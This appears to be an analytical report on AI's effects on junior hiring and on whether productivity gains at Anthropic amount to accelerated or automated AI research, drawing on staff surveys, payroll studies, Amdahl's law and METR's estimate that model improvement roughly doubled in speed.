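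Managers increasingly wrote about autonomy and judgement in their notes on technical candidates, while specialist knowledge made up a smaller share of the assessment. This seems to conflict with the view of the 2025 interviewee who thought that reviewing AI's work would require more specialisation. They could both be right if managers are hiring for the work Claude cannot do today and the interviewee was thinking about which mistakes will be hardest to find later.

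Hiring fewer juniors extends the paradox of supervision from individuals to the whole profession. Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. A single company can avoid the problem by recruiting people trained elsewhere, but this stops working if every company does it. Anthropic's researchers concede that none of Anthropic's measures to protect its staff, such as moving people into new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

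Critics quoted in the Guardian questioned why Anthropic had published the study. Bot Mutiny quotes Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, who said it read like the work of a company that wanted to sell shares. He also objected that no outside auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to give work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

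Posada's objection about auditing is the more important one, because outsiders can't check staff records and agent logs that only Anthropic holds. Baker accepts the hiring figures but disputes the policy.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

Most workers get much less from AI than Anthropic's staff do, at least by their own estimates. Sacher and colleagues put largely the same questions to 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the other adults said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI. Part of the gap may come from the kind of work, since many Anthropic employees write code. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, compared with 28% for US workers. If those impressions are accurate, most employers have so far had less reason than Anthropic to cut back on junior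 staff.

Some companies have still cut back on hiring. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the researchers behind the workforce study interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so the interviews don't show what happens at firms that use little AI.

Payroll data cover many more firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Dominguez reports that an August 2026 update put the gap at about 19% and attributed it to fewer hires rather than more layoffs. In July 2026, McCrory still saw no significant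 effect on the US labour market as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). The two findings are compatible because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that job markets exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He suggested that companies might be reversing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm. Their results also held when they excluded technology companies, so a slump in that industry can't explain the whole gap. But adjusting for firm-wide shocks would not remove a shock that hit one occupation, such as programming, across many firms.

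## Whether faster engineers mean automated AI research

Some people infer from productivity figures like Anthropic's 50% that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If Claude makes the people who build it more productive, the next model should arrive sooner and make them more productive still. Anthropic's 2025 report contains no estimate of this effect, and its figures imply only a modest one at the time. Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though people still led most of the work.

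### From productivity to progress

*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea of automated AI research to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. The usual term is now recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A weaker form of recursive self-improvement could start much earlier, because an AI that only writes code still helps to build the next one.

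The 2025 report has evidence on both sides. The extra experiments that the pre-training team ran with Claude Code could lead directly to better models. One researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. But staff kept strategy, design and "taste" for themselves, and they reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. Claude's effect on AI progress therefore depends on whether the main limit is the number of experiments a team can run, which Claude was already increasing, or the choice of experiments, where it had hardly begun to help.

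The argument also runs together three quantities that can move separately:

- **Output per engineer** is how much code or other work one person produces in a given time.
- **The share of research done by AI** is how much of the work of building a model Claude does instead of a person.
- **The speed of AI progress** is how quickly the models improve.

If engineers had Claude write ten times as many tests, their output would rise sharply, but the next model might be no better. Claude could do 95% of a project's tasks, and the project could still take a year because everyone was waiting for a training run. One good idea from Claude could also speed up progress even if people still did nearly all the work.

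### Why a 50% gain shrinks

Let s be the share of the time needed to build a better model that goes on work AI can speed up, and let k be how many times faster that work becomes. The whole process then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a model takes 100 weeks to build, and 50 of them go to work that AI speeds up, so s = 0.5. If AI makes that work 1.5 times as fast (k = 1.5), those 50 weeks shrink to about 33. The other 50 don't change, so the total is about 83 weeks and the whole process is 1.2 times as fast. Even if the AI-assisted work took no time at all, 50 weeks would remain, so the whole process can't become more than twice as fast, however large k is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

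The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Using the 59% of work that involved Claude would be wrong, because respondents seem to have estimated the 50% gain for their work as a whole, and the formula would then discount that gain twice. The part that doesn't speed up includes experiments and training runs, whose duration depends on the available computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a rough rule that the speed-up in progress equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 1.5 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 1.25. To double the pace, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are a judgement, but a 50% gain among engineers is unlikely to bring close to 50% faster progress unless computing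 power hardly matters.

Amdahl's formula could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. A team that can code an experiment in an hour may test ten ideas instead of spending a week arguing about which one to test.

A more important reply is that s can grow. If AI-assisted work becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as fast when s is 0.5 and 5.3 times as fast when s is 0.9. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI may well take over the remaining tasks. Favaro and Clark say most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Research taste might be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining jokes. They concede that today's training methods may not be able to produce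 it, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow everything down. Even if AI took over all the research, computing power would still limit its pace.

### What staff said about later models

Since November 2025, Anthropic has also surveyed small groups of staff for its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. It has asked them about productivity and whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

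| Model | Staff surveyed | Reported productivity gain | Could it replace a junior researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Median 100%, mean 220% | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median 100%, mean 152% | None thought so, even with three months of work on its tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | From a larger poll, about 300% | One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on its tools |

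The doubling from 50% in August to 100% in November is not a trend, because the November survey went mainly to heavy users of Claude Code. The samples are also small. Even if the 18 people had been a random sample of such users, a count of zero would be consistent with up to 15% of the whole group thinking that Claude could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower the numbers for Mythos Preview, as they had for the previous model, so the answers depend on how people understand the question.

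METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of this kind in its February 2026 risk report. METR said the results "provide little evidence about the level of overall risk", because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them and the difficulty people have in estimating their own gains. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate it fully. That seems right, because a model that can't replace any single researcher may still make all of them much faster.

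A March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's June report was better designed. It asked 130 people from the research teams only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the extra dashboards and minor fixes that complicate the 2025 figure. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, that would slightly more than double the pace of progress. In the model's system card, published the month after the poll, Anthropic put the overall acceleration "well short" of a doubling. The company thought the true gain in output was somewhat lower than staff reported, which would explain at least part of the difference.

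### What Claude was doing by June 2026

Press accounts of the June report differ on how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. The Next Web titled its article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the share at over 90%. Both figures appear in the report. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the production codebase as of May 2026. The 90% figure is a public estimate by Anthropic's leaders that also counts scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and because some of the remaining code is generated automatically rather than typed by people.

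Neither percentage measures how much faster anyone works. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The June report also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

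Its tests of research ability are more useful here. In one, Claude was given a program that trains a small AI model and had to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparisons between the models and with the human researcher are still fair.

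In another test, agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

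Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

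### The research automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to directly measure the share of research done by AI. Its research automation index grades each task on a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where no human takes part. Anthropic applied the scale to about 15,000 sampled tasks in 542 categories. Claude was "leading" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none was fully autonomous.

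Claude also did most of the rating. It chose the same level as a member of staff 59% of the time, whereas two members of staff agreed only 35% of the time. So Claude was not an obviously worse judge than the people it replaced, but the low agreement among staff suggests that the levels are hard to tell apart. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but if Claude consistently gives itself credit in borderline cases, 26% is too high. The same bias would probably have affected the February figure too, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact percentage.

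The 26% can't be used as s in Amdahl's formula, because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead, and the tasks it leads may be quick or unimportant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does. Staff presumably handed over the easiest work first, though models are also improving.

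In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached a similar stage, its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI, in OpenAI's data people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and the success rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures do. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

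### Measuring the speed of progress

None of those figures measures how quickly the models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had increased the speed of research significantly but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

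By then, METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

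Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on a factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If that guess is right, without the extra help from AI Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice.

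The acceleration did not require automated researchers, since people who work much faster can apparently speed up progress a great deal while still directing the research. Bot Mutiny notes that METR found AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

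Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them, so the index may be a poor guide to open-ended work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though one member of its team received a job offer from the company during the talks and turned it down. METR also doesn't seem to have merely confirmed its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.
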